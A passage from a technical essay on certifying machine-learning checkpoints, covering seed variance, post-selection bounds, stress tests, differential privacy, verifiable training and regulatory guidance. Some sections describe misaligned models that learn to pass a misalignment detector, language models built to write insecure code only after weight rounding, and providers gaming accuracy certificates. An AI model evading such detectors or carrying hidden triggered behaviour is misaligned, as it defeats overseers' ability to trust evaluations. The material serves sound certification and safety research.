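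Small proxy models can also exaggerate the variation between training runs or miss a problem altogether. Zhao and colleagues found clusters in a small model that were absent from one three times as large. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, only models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned on both seeds, so a developer relying on 8-billion-parameter proxies would have seen no consistent effect.

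In partial reinitialisation, which Zhao and colleagues used on Qwen2.5, the developer randomises the last layers of the large model itself and trains it further. This takes little enough compute to repeat dozens of times. However, all the copies start with the same remaining layers from one pretraining run, so they are likely to share any flaws in those layers. Randomising the last layers also damages the model, and the copies did not recover the original's full MMLU score. Some of the variation between them may reflect the difficulty of repairing that damage rather than anything that happens in ordinary training.

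Repeating only the post-training is the most natural choice, and in the experiments of Chang and colleagues it took about 30 GPU-hours per model, a twenty-fifth of the compute used for pretraining. Within a recipe, the post-training seed accounted for about 37% of the variance in how often models failed, but for hardly any of the variation in which prompts they failed on. Ten copies post-trained from one pretrained model could therefore have similar weaknesses, while another pretraining run would have produced a model with different ones. Repeating post-training may be more informative when it includes reinforcement learning, since Deng and colleagues found that models trained from the same recipe can start to cheat at quite different times.

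A developer could also branch a run late in pretraining. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Lu and others in which branches of one run differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text, but refused differently after identical post-training. Branching adds some variation from pretraining for a small fraction of the compute that full reruns would take. The branches still share the other 99% of the text, so anything already fixed by the time they split would be the same in all of them.

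## Choosing one run and certifying it

A developer who trains several models will usually deploy only the one with the best test results. Choosing this way rarely does harm, but the chosen model's test result tends to overstate how good the model is, because the developer would have picked another model if the result had been worse.

### The best of twenty

Suppose a developer trains 20 models with different seeds, tests them all on the same 3,000 inputs and keeps one that never fails. For a single model, 3,000 inputs without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, because a model that fails slightly more often than that has only a 5% chance of passing. But if all 20 models are that bad and pass or fail independently, there is a 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, chance that at least one passes and the developer wrongly claims with 95% confidence that its failure rate is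 at most 0.1%.

The finite-list bound from PAC learning fixes this, with the 20 models as the list. Each model gets an error probability of 0.05/20, a correction known as the union bound, and with no failures the bound on the chosen model becomes

ln(20/0.05) / 3,000 ≈ 0.2%

Rink and Brannath (2022) use the same reasoning in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*. The bound holds for all candidates at once, so it doesn't matter how the developer chose among them. But all 20 runs count as candidates, including any the developer dropped after a glance at their scores.

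Alternatively, the developer can choose first and then test only the chosen model on 3,000 fresh inputs. If it passes, the bound is 0.1% again. This takes 6,000 inputs in total, almost exactly as many as the union bound needs to reach 0.1% with 20 models on one shared set. The fresh test's bound doesn't depend on the number of runs, so it is valid even if nobody counted them. However, if the chosen model fails and the developer tries the runner-up on the same inputs, the selection problem returns. When data are scarce, Rink and Brannath recommend taking several promising models into the final test and correcting for their number. In their simulations, this led to better models than committing to one beforehand.

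The union bound is too pessimistic when the runs fail on the same inputs. Twenty identical models, for example, need no more correction than one. Yang and Chen found in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) that picking the best of 27 related language models can require the same correction as picking the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones. The number depends on how correlated the models are on the score used to rank them. In one family of fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 for the average of two benchmark scores, because nearly all the noise in that average came from the smaller benchmark. A certifier who hasn't measured this correlation should use the union bound.

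An outsider often doesn't know how many runs there were, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden tries there could have been without invalidating a published result. If f has no failures on m test inputs, the claim that R(f) is below p remains valid at confidence 1 − δ for up to δ/(1 − p)^m tries.

| Claimed bound after 3,000 inputs without a failure | Runs for which the claim keeps 95% confidence |
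|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.2% | 20 |
| 0.3% | about 400 |
| 0.5% | about 170,000 |

A reader who distrusts the developer's count can rely on a slightly weaker claim, but only if the developer fixed the set of candidates before seeing any test results.

Companies do select in this way. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes. The leaderboard let some companies test models privately and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. To see how much a second try could raise a score, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Leaderboards also have weaknesses besides selection. When Yang and Chen compared neighbouring models on a different leaderboard, 391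 of 394 differences were too small to be significant, even without a correction for selection.

### When choosing improves the model

Choosing between two copies of one model achieves nothing, but choosing between runs that really differ can achieve a lot. If test results and true failure rates are roughly normally distributed across runs, the winner's expected lead on new inputs is

observed lead × (variance of R(f) / variance of test results)

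Jordan's lucky seeds illustrate both extremes. For BERT-base, the standard deviation of the test score was 0.80 points and that of the true accuracy 0.21, so only about 7% of a lead should carry over to new data. For BERT-large the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, and about 86% should carry over. A BERT-large run that scores 3 points above average is probably about 2.6 points better, whereas the same lead for BERT-base is worth about 0.2 points. (BERT-large training is unstable, so much of the gain may come from avoiding failed runs.)

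Runs often differ more in accuracy under a distribution shift, but a held-out test from the original distribution may not show which run is best after the shift. Among 1,000 image classifiers that Jordan trained on ImageNet, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. A developer who cares about sketches has to compare the runs on sketches, and then needs new sketches to certify the chosen run.

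### Choosing the most robust seed

Certified robustness can vary much more between runs than accuracy does. For *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Minh Le and Phuong Cao trained ten small networks with different seeds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ten to detect frost in images of Mars. They ran a verifier on 100 test images from each dataset, allowing five minutes per image, to try to prove that changing each pixel by up to ε would never change the network's answer. The table shows the results for all three values of ε on MNIST and three of the six on Mars.

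| Images | ε | Average share proved robust | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between two halves of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

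The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars. These values are small partly because Le and Cao stopped each run once its test accuracy reached a fixed threshold.

On MNIST, the seeds clearly differ in robustness, since the networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other. The Mars results are less clear. With 100 images, independent errors alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points, which would account for most of the spread at every ε except 0.0009. The correlation of 0.31 between halves comes from ten networks and has a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.79. If 0.31 is accurate for halves of 50 images, the standard formula for lengthening a test gives a correlation of about 0.90 for sets of 1,000. The weak correlation may therefore mean only that 50 images are too few to tell these networks apart.

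Le and Cao argue that picking the most robust seed is unsound because it amounts to tuning the seed after the evaluation. They say a huge gain from a new seed is not evidence that the network has learned the structure of the task, and they warn that the chosen seed may not remain the most robust on new data. They reject the reply that verification concerns one specific network rather than the architecture.

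If a sound verifier proves that a network keeps its answer everywhere within ε of some image, the proof holds however many other networks the developer discarded. It has no failure probability δ that selection could increase. But the share of images with such a proof is estimated from a sample, and selection does affect that estimate. If the verifier succeeds on 90 of 100 randomly drawn images, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the share is at least 84% for a network chosen in advance, and at least about 80% for the best of ten. Lowering the guarantee by about four percentage points is worthwhile for a much more robust network, as it clearly would have been on MNIST.

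Le and Cao's objection is decisive when someone presents the best seed as evidence for a training method. They list 11 papers that claim improvements of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness without giving confidence intervals. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) shows how the choice of seed can make a method look better than it is. Its main table gives a certified robustness of 74% for one MNIST network, but an appendix shows that this was the best of ten seeds, which averaged 70.7%.

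A large spread between seeds may also be a reason to change the training method. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way. Methods that train for provable robustness gave much more consistent results in *CTBENCH* (2024), where the standard deviation of certified accuracy over three seeds was at most 0.21 points on MNIST and 0.68 on CIFAR-10 with small changes to the pixels. Three seeds are very few, but these figures are far below the 28.9 points.

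Proofs also depend on the verifier being correct. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with hidden counterexamples, so any "proof" of robustness must be wrong. For one network, a version of the verifier that Le and Cao used wrongly certified every such case. A developer who keeps whichever network gets the most proofs may make this problem worse by selecting for the verifier's mistakes.

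### Deploying several runs together

Instead of choosing one run, a developer can deploy several as an *ensemble*. The simplest way is to send each input to one of K models at random. The system's failure rate is then the average of the K values of R(f). If the runs differ only in their seeds, this average has the same expected value over seeds as a single run's failure rate, but 1/K of the variance. The system is therefore less likely to be unusually bad, but also less likely to be unusually good.

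More often, all K models answer and the system takes a vote or averages their outputs, which removes many of the mistakes that only a minority of the models make. Jordan weakened the training of an image classifier in two ways, by leaving out data augmentation or by using only a fifth of the data. Single models averaged 87.5% accuracy in both cases, while large ensembles reached 91.2% without augmentation and 89.8% with the reduced data.

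If 10% of runs share a fault, a vote among five models fails only when at least three have it, which happens 0.9% of the time. But if 60% of runs share the fault, the vote fails 68% of the time, more often than a single run. In the toy table of runs and inputs, a vote among very many runs would fail on x3 and x4, which most runs get wrong. Its failure rate would be 0.0085, compared with an average of 0.0058 for single runs.

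An ensemble therefore doesn't repair a structural failure, such as reliance on surgical ink, or a flaw that all the models inherited from one pretrained checkpoint. Teney and colleagues similarly note that averaging reduces variance but does not recover useful features that standard training misses. An ensemble also needs its own test, takes up to K times as much compute to run, and is awkward for language models, because five differently worded answers have no obvious majority.

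### What a passed stress test adds

Retraining shows how common bad runs are, and a stress test shows something about the checkpoint at hand. Bayes' rule combines the two. Let s be the share of bad runs and c the share of bad runs that the stress test catches, and assume that good runs always pass. Then

P(bad | passed) = s(1 − c) / (s(1 − c) + 1 − s)

Suppose 10 runs in 100 are bad and the test catches 90% of them. One bad run and 90 good ones pass, so a run that has passed is bad with probability 1/91, or 1.1%. If the test cannot detect the fault, all 100 pass and the probability stays at 10%.

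| Share of bad runs | Test catches none | Test catches 60% | Test catches 90% | Test catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 26% | 26% | 12% | 3.4% | 0.35% |

The last row is for a developer who has seen ten good runs out of ten and wants to assume the worst case consistent with that result at 95% confidence. To count good runs, the developer must be able to recognise bad ones. If the same stress test is the only way to do this, the estimate of s will also miss any fault that the test can't detect.

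The catch rate matters as much as the share of bad runs, but developers rarely measure it. *Calibrating alignment evals* makes this criticism of tests for whether a model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. A 97% pass rate is much more reassuring if the test catches 99% of faults than if it catches 60%. Developers can measure the catch rate by planting faults in some models. If the test catches 29 out of 29, the catch rate is at least 90% with 95% confidence, though only for faults like the planted ones.

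Matt MacDermott's 2025 post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes a test. In its example, 90% of training attempts produce a misaligned model, and the test gives the right verdict on 90% of aligned and 90% of misaligned models. Out of 100 attempts, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass on average. The developer therefore ends up with an aligned model half the time, the same probability as when the first attempt passes.

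The outcome is probably much worse if the developer penalises the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that for every misaligned model that fails, a slight change in weights would give a misaligned model that passes. Training would then tend to find the model that passes, and the chance of an aligned model would stay at about 10%. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals related to alignment, so developers have to decide which to train on and which to hold back. A certificate should rest on at least one relevant stress test that played no part in training.

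MacDermott's 50% is consistent with the selection effect in the example of the 20 models because it relies on a known share of aligned models. A bound with confidence 1 − δ has to hold even if every run is bad, and in that case retraining until a model passes always ends with a false certificate.

In practice nobody knows the share of bad runs exactly, and every failed run is evidence about it. One commenter on the post expected attempts to be correlated, because alignment might be so easy that many ideas work or so hard that hardly any do. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a new procedure produces bad models in 10% of runs or in all of them, and a stress test again catches 90% of bad models and passes every good one. If the first model passes, the probability that it is bad is 11%. If the first model fails and the second passes, the probability that the second is bad is 53%,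 and if three fail before one passes, it is 99%. The passing model has the same test result in all three cases, so a reader who doesn't know about the failed runs can't tell how likely it is to be bad.

### A sample certificate

The following certificate is for an invented model that reads patients' messages to a health service and flags emergencies.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact weights | The file with this SHA-256 hash: (64 characters). 16-bit weights, software version 4.2, flagging threshold 0.30. |
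| Property | The model flags a message that describes an emergency. Each missed emergency is a failure. Two doctors decide which messages describe emergencies, and a third settles disagreements. |
| Input distribution | Emergency messages in English that patients sent through the app from January to June 2026, at most one per patient. |
| Claim and evidence | R(f) is below 0.1%. The model missed none of 3,000 messages. |
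| What was random | The draw of the 3,000 messages, which took place after the choice of model. |
| δ | 0.05 for this claim. |
| Selection history | The team trained 20 models on the same data with different seeds. Two failed the stress tests. The team chose run 11 from the other 18 by its results on 3,000 separate messages, and used the final test set once. |
| Shifts tested | On fresh messages with many spelling errors, 0 failures in 600: below 0.5%. On fresh messages from parents about their children, 4 failures in 600: below 1.6%. δ is 0.05 for each. |
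| Shifts not tested | Other languages, transcribed phone calls, messages sent after June 2026. The certificate makes no claim about these. |

The hash is necessary because a name like "run 11" can end up on the wrong file, and, as Chang and colleagues showed, even the seed doesn't reliably reproduce a model. Singh and colleagues note that customers aren't guaranteed to get the version of a model that appears on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Publishing the hash before drawing the final 3,000 messages also helps show outsiders that the team chose the run first.

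A model that flags every message would satisfy this property, so the health service also needs a limit on false alarms, tested separately on ordinary messages. The input distribution is restricted to emergencies because a random sample of all messages might contain too few of them. If one message in 1,000 describes an emergency, a sample of 3,000 would contain only about three, and flagging them all would provide almost no evidence about how often the model misses emergencies.

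The certificate contains three bounds, each with a δ of 0.05, so the chance that at least one of them is false could be as high as 15%. For 95% confidence in all three together, the team could use a δ of 0.05/3 for each, which would raise the main bound from 0.1% to 0.14%.

Because the final test used fresh messages, the selection history matters only for faults that the test doesn't measure. Yang and Chen would like leaderboards to ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer fixed the set of candidates before seeing any results, though they warn that declaring a number proves nothing by itself. In the sample certificate, two of the 20 runs failed the stress tests. If these tests catch 90% of bad runs, there is about a 1.2% chance that the chosen run is bad and they missed it. This figure is rough, because two failures in 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of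 up to 28%, which would raise the chance to 4.4%. The team should report the figure separately from δ, together with the assumed catch rate, since testing more messages from the same distribution wouldn't correct a wrong assumption about that rate.

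## Carrying a certificate over to a retrained or updated model

The sample certificate identifies its model by a hash of the weights, so it no longer applies if any weight changes. Developers change weights often, and repeating every test each time takes a lot of work. How much of the old evidence stays useful depends on what they changed.

For any old model f and new model f′,

R(f′) ≤ R(f) + d

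where d is the probability of an input that f gets right and f′ gets wrong. The old bound is worth keeping if d is small. Checking this can be cheap, because d cannot exceed the rate at which the two models give different answers, and counting differences takes no labels. If both models agree on 30,000 fresh inputs, d is below 0.01% with 95% confidence. An old bound of 0.1% then becomes 0.11% for the new model, with a total error probability of at most 10%.

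But the inputs have to come from the certificate's own distribution. At the earlier rate of one emergency per 1,000 messages, 30,000 random messages include only about 30 emergencies, and d among them could still be 10%. The shortcut is also better suited to models that choose from a few possible answers, because two language models rarely write the same paragraph and someone has to judge both.

| Change | Old evidence that is still useful | What lapses |
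|---|---|---|
| Compression | The old bound, after adding a bound on d | Formal proofs, calibrated thresholds, stress-test results |
| New fine-tuning | Known weaknesses, as a list of inputs to try | Every bound on R(f), including those for unrelated tasks |
| New post-training from the same pretrained weights | The prompts that the old model failed on | The overall failure rate |
| Full retraining on the same data | The share of bad runs, and structural failures | Everything specific to the old checkpoint |
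| Retraining on new data | The test protocol, and guarantees that hold for every data set | Also the share of bad runs, if the developer measured it on the old data |

Compression stores a model's weights with fewer bits or removes some of the weights. It usually changes few answers, but the compressed model needs to be checked. In 2024 Kazuki Egashira and colleagues built language models that behaved well at full precision but wrote insecure code after standard rounding of their weights. A formal proof about the original network doesn't cover the rounded one, because the two have different weights.

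After fine-tuning, d is rarely small, because the developer fine-tunes the model to change its answers. Fine-tuning can also affect behaviour far outside the new task. Fraser and colleagues found that training on harmless data made their models more willing to fulfil unsafe requests. Safety tests are therefore still needed even when the new data covers only a harmless topic such as invoices.

After new post-training, the old model's worst prompts are a good place to start looking for failures, because Chang and colleagues found that such models agree closely on which prompts they fail. The developer still has to measure the failure rate again. If the new post-training used those prompts as examples, success on them is weak evidence of success on similar ones.

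A full retraining on the same data is another draw from the same procedure. A developer who has estimated the share of bad runs can use that figure as the prior in Bayes' rule, and then needs a new stress test and a new held-out test. If the data change, even this estimate may no longer hold. Last year's test messages can also easily end up in this year's training set, which would make them unusable as held-out data.

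### Running the old test again

The developer can test the new model on the same 3,000 inputs, which are as good as fresh ones if nobody used the earlier results to make the new model. For ten versions planned in advance, the union bound allows each version an error probability of 0.05/10, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures from 0.1% to 0.18%.

Usually the earlier results do have some influence. Suppose the team learns only whether each version passed, and may react to that in any way it likes. There are then at most 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, models that it could end up testing, one for each possible history of passes and failures. The union bound over all of them gives

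ln(1,023/0.05) / 3,000 ≈ 0.33%

This is a moderate price for ten releases. It no longer holds once someone reads the failed messages and fixes those cases.

### Differential privacy

Some guarantees never concerned a checkpoint in the first place. The best-known example is *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's data can influence the outcome of training. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

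P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + η

Here ε measures the privacy loss and η is a small allowance for exceptions. Most authors write δ for η, but that δ is unrelated to the confidence parameter. All the probability in the definition comes from the randomness in training. The definition doesn't require the data to be a random sample or mention any distribution of inputs. The usual method limits how much each example can contribute to the weight update at each step, then adds random noise to the combined update.

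Suppose ε is 0.1 and η is negligible. If 20% of the training runs without a patient's record would produce a model that correctly predicts the patient's diagnosis, then at most 22.1% of the runs with the record would. The guarantee does not establish whether the deployed model predicts the diagnosis correctly.

Inspecting one set of weights can't confirm a guarantee about the training procedure, such as privacy. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the weights w is perfectly private. A second procedure returns w if a certain patient is in the data and different weights otherwise, so its output reveals whether that patient was included. When the patient is in the data, both procedures return w, and an auditor who has only the weights can't tell which procedure produced them.

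Experiments can still refute the claim. An auditor can train many models with and without a planted example and try to tell the two groups apart. If the auditor detects the example in 50% of the runs that contain it and in 1% of those that don't, ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. Thomas Steinke and colleagues showed in 2023 that planting many examples at random can provide such evidence from a single run. Failing to find a leak doesn't prove the claim, because a better attack might have found one.

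Differential privacy also offers something that most modern training methods lack, namely stability that follows from a proof. Take one training example and replace it with a fresh one. The model trained on the altered data now meets the original example as a new input, and its probability of failing there is at most e^ε times what it was before, plus η. Averaging over examples, data sets and noise gives

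R(A) ≤ e^ε × (average training error) + η

With ε = 0.1, an average training error of 1% limits R(A) to about 1.1%, but with ε = 8, the factor e^ε is almost 3,000 and the bound is useless. Raef Bassily and colleagues proved a related result in 2016 that covers the model actually obtained, with high probability over the data and the noise. For certification, a held-out test is simpler and usually gives a much tighter bound.

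A differential privacy guarantee survives retraining on new data, since it holds for every data set. It does not show that other findings still hold after retraining, unless the data hardly change. The factor e^ε limits how much the probability of an outcome can grow when one example is replaced, and it becomes e^(kε) when k examples are replaced. With ε = 0.1, if 1% of training runs were bad before, up to 2.7% could be bad after 10 replacements, and after 100 the guarantee gives no useful limit.

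### Unlearning

When a person asks a developer to delete their data, the developer must decide what to do with a model already trained on it. *Exact unlearning* requires the resulting model to match what training from scratch without the data would have produced. *Approximate unlearning* allows a small statistical difference, defined much as in differential privacy. Sosnin and colleagues point out that differentially private training automatically meets the approximate version, though it often greatly reduces performance.

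Claims of unlearning are also claims about how a model was produced. In 2022 Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed that training on data sets with and without a given example can lead to the same weights, and argued that only an audit of the unlearning procedure could establish that unlearning took place. Even successful unlearning doesn't preserve the certificate, because the new model is at best as good as a freshly retrained one, which would need its own test.

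One method of exact unlearning preserves part of the evidence. SISA training splits the data among several models, combines their answers, and retrains only the model that saw the deleted example. Suppose five models decide by majority vote, and at least four are right on 2,995 of 3,000 fresh test inputs. Replacing any one model leaves at least three correct votes on those inputs. The failure rate of the combined answer is therefore below 0.35% with 95% confidence, however well the replacement performs, as long as the developer replaces only one model.

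### Checking where a checkpoint came from

A guarantee about a procedure applies to a delivered checkpoint only if that procedure produced the checkpoint. In *verifiable training*, the trainer has to show someone else that it did.

The most direct way is a cryptographic proof that every step of the computation was correct, but such proofs are slow. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove a single training step of an image classifier on 16 inputs. They propose an audit by repetition instead:

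1. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and combines the hashes of all the saved files into one short hash.
2. An auditor repeats the training with the same data, settings and random numbers, and calculates the same short hash.
3. If the two hashes differ, the parties compare intermediate hashes, halving the interval each time, until they find the first step on which they disagree. For 1,000 saved files this takes about ten comparisons.
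4. A judge repeats only that step.

The obstacle is that an honest trainer and an honest auditor with different graphics processors soon get different weights, because of rounding differences like those in the reruns by Chang and colleagues. Calculating with more digits and then rounding removes most of the discrepancies, but not those near a rounding boundary. If one machine gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers turns a tiny difference into a difference of 1. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have the trainer record which way it rounded such borderline numbers, and the auditor rounds them the same way. With this method they reproduced training exactly on three types of processor, for models of 23 million and 117 million parameters. These models are tiny compared with current language models, and the auditor has to repeat the training run.

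A perfect match shows that this data set and these random numbers produce this checkpoint, but not that the trainer drew the numbers honestly. Someone could try 1,000 seeds, keep the most convenient one and pass the audit. Similarly, training 20 differentially private models and publishing the best is a different procedure from a single run and has a weaker guarantee. One remedy is to fix the code and data before taking the seed from a source the trainer can't control.

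Repeating the training has a further drawback for differential privacy, because an auditor who knows the noise can subtract it. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem because they prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. In 2024, Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues built one for differentially private training, which took about 100 hours for a small image classifier.

Similar proofs can certify a finished model's accuracy while keeping its weights secret. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that many of these schemes only cover the model's behaviour on a fixed audit data set, so a dishonest provider can engineer the training data to suit that set. In one demonstration, the attacker could certify over 99% accuracy for a model that got less than 30% right on fresh samples from the same distribution.

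The cryptography worked as intended, but the statistical guarantee failed. If the auditor had drawn the test examples after the provider committed to the weights, a model with 30% accuracy would almost never have scored 99%. Langford's game between developer and verifier requires this order, and a zero-knowledge proof does not remove the need for it. Luck and colleagues define stricter security requirements for such certificates and give a protocol that provably meets them.

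### Bounding every model that changed data could produce

Differential privacy compares the probabilities of models. *Abstract gradient training*, the method of Sosnin and colleagues, instead encloses all the models that training could have reached. The user states which changes to the data to allow, such as up to n wrong labels or up to n deleted examples. The method then finds a set Θ of weights such that

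M(D̃) ∈ Θ for every allowed data set D̃

The original data set is one of the allowed ones, so the deployed model has weights in Θ. If a prediction is correct for all weights in Θ, it is correct for the deployed model and for every model the allowed changes could have produced, with no averaging and no failure probability δ.

The simplest version tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each weight. At every training step, it computes how far the allowed changes could push each weight up or down, starting from anywhere in the current range, and widens the range accordingly. Training typically takes less than twice as long as it would without this tracking.

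The ranges can become far too wide. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and each step replaces w with w − 0.5(w − ȳ), where ȳ is the average of 100 labels between 0 and 1, one of which may be wrong. The error shifts ȳ by at most 0.01 either way, so the true range of w is never wider than 0.02. But w appears twice in the formula, and the simple method combines its highest value in one place with its lowest in the other. The computed range therefore grows by more than half at every step, and after ten steps it is 1.13 wide, which is wider than the range of the labels.

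Exact optimisation avoids this but is much slower. For a model with 10 weights, 128 training examples and one possible wrong label, it reduced the combined width of the ranges from 340 to 15, but took 54 minutes instead of 2 seconds. For larger networks, Sosnin and colleagues used the simple version, often on only part of the network. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the last layer of a small classifier on eye scans showing a disease absent from its earlier training data. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the model before fine-tuning until about 600 of the 3,000 new scans in each batch could carry wrong labels.

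Testing on fresh inputs can extend the result from single predictions to a failure rate. If every model in Θ is right on 2,990 of 3,000 fresh inputs, each has a failure rate below 0.56% with 95% confidence. Sosnin and colleagues suggest using the certificate in unlearning, where a system could stay online after deletion requests if its answers provably would not change. The certificate then holds until the number of requests exceeds n.

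This analysis assumes the same starting weights, data order and settings. A run with a new seed can produce weights outside Θ. A rerun on other hardware might too, because the analysis covers changes to the data but not differences in rounding. Nobody has applied it to a model anywhere near the size of a current language model.

### What regulators accept

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change to a medical device. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA authorise a list of changes in advance. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each, though other changes may still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change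 Control Plan* (2025).

A predetermined change control plan describes the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their risks. An earlier version of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), spells out the methods. The manufacturer states what will trigger retraining, where new data will come from and how it will keep test data away from the developers. The FDA reviews these parts of the procedure once, but each new version of the model must also meet criteria fixed in advance, on test data independent of its training data. If it fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change.

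The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original device and the previous version. This is sensible because, if each version could be half a point worse than the last, ten updates could lower performance by five points and still pass every comparison with the previous version. The FDA also asks how manufacturers will avoid overfitting to test data that they use repeatedly.

As an exception, the manufacturer may test again if an investigation traces a failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a broken scanner. But a manufacturer who finds an excuse for every failure is choosing the luckiest test. Frequent updates also increase the testing each version needs. To be 95% sure that all of twelve monthly versions fail on less than 0.1% of inputs, the manufacturer needs about 5,500 fresh inputs without a failure for each version, compared with 3,000 for a single version.

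The rules for newer systems are still incomplete. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to finalise its broader guidance on the life cycle of AI devices, which has been in draft since January 2025, and to draft advice on generative AI in the coming year. In August, FDA (2026) opened a discussion paper on generative AI devices for comment. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) describes a proposal in that paper to let developers of foundation models give the agency confidential information about the models inside other companies' devices. This information would have to identify the exact model version, because otherwise it could describe a model that the device no longer uses.

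The European Union Aviation Safety Agency separates the two kinds of evidence more explicitly. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the agency asks applicants to show that training is reproducible and to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm. It also asks them to test the trained model's performance, stability and robustness. Applicants evaluate the model again after converting it for the aircraft's hardware, which may include compressing it. The paper is guidance. The agency published a first proposal for formal specifications in November 2025.

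The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in letting developers use evidence about one model to support the safety of another. In its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that evaluation is integral to a model's entire life cycle. They must normally bring in independent evaluators, but a model can be exempt if it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Comparable benchmark scores are one of the criteria for similarity. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that such models may also be exempt from the requirement to publish summaries. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains three models of different sizes together, demonstrates that one is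 safe and applies similar safeguards to another.

Whether a safety result for the largest model carries over to a smaller one depends on the risk. If the largest model can't help anyone build a weapon, a smaller one with lower scores on the relevant tests probably can't either. The inference is much weaker for refusals, because models with equal benchmark scores can fail on different prompts, and a smaller model may be easier to trick.

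Developers face the same choice shortly before a release, when the model is still changing. According to OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1, outside red-teamers and the tests for dangerous capabilities used a near-final checkpoint, while the tests for disallowed content used the release version. OpenAI judged that the results from the near-final checkpoint still applied because the later changes were small post-training improvements on the same base model. Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports tests for dangerous capabilities on six snapshots, from an early one with little fine-tuning to the final model.

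OpenAI's division is defensible, since a little extra post-training is more likely to change what a model refuses than what it can do. Testing several snapshots, as Anthropic did, shows how much the results change during training. If they hardly change, a result from the second-to-last snapshot is decent evidence about the last, but bounding a failure rate still requires testing the weights that people will use.
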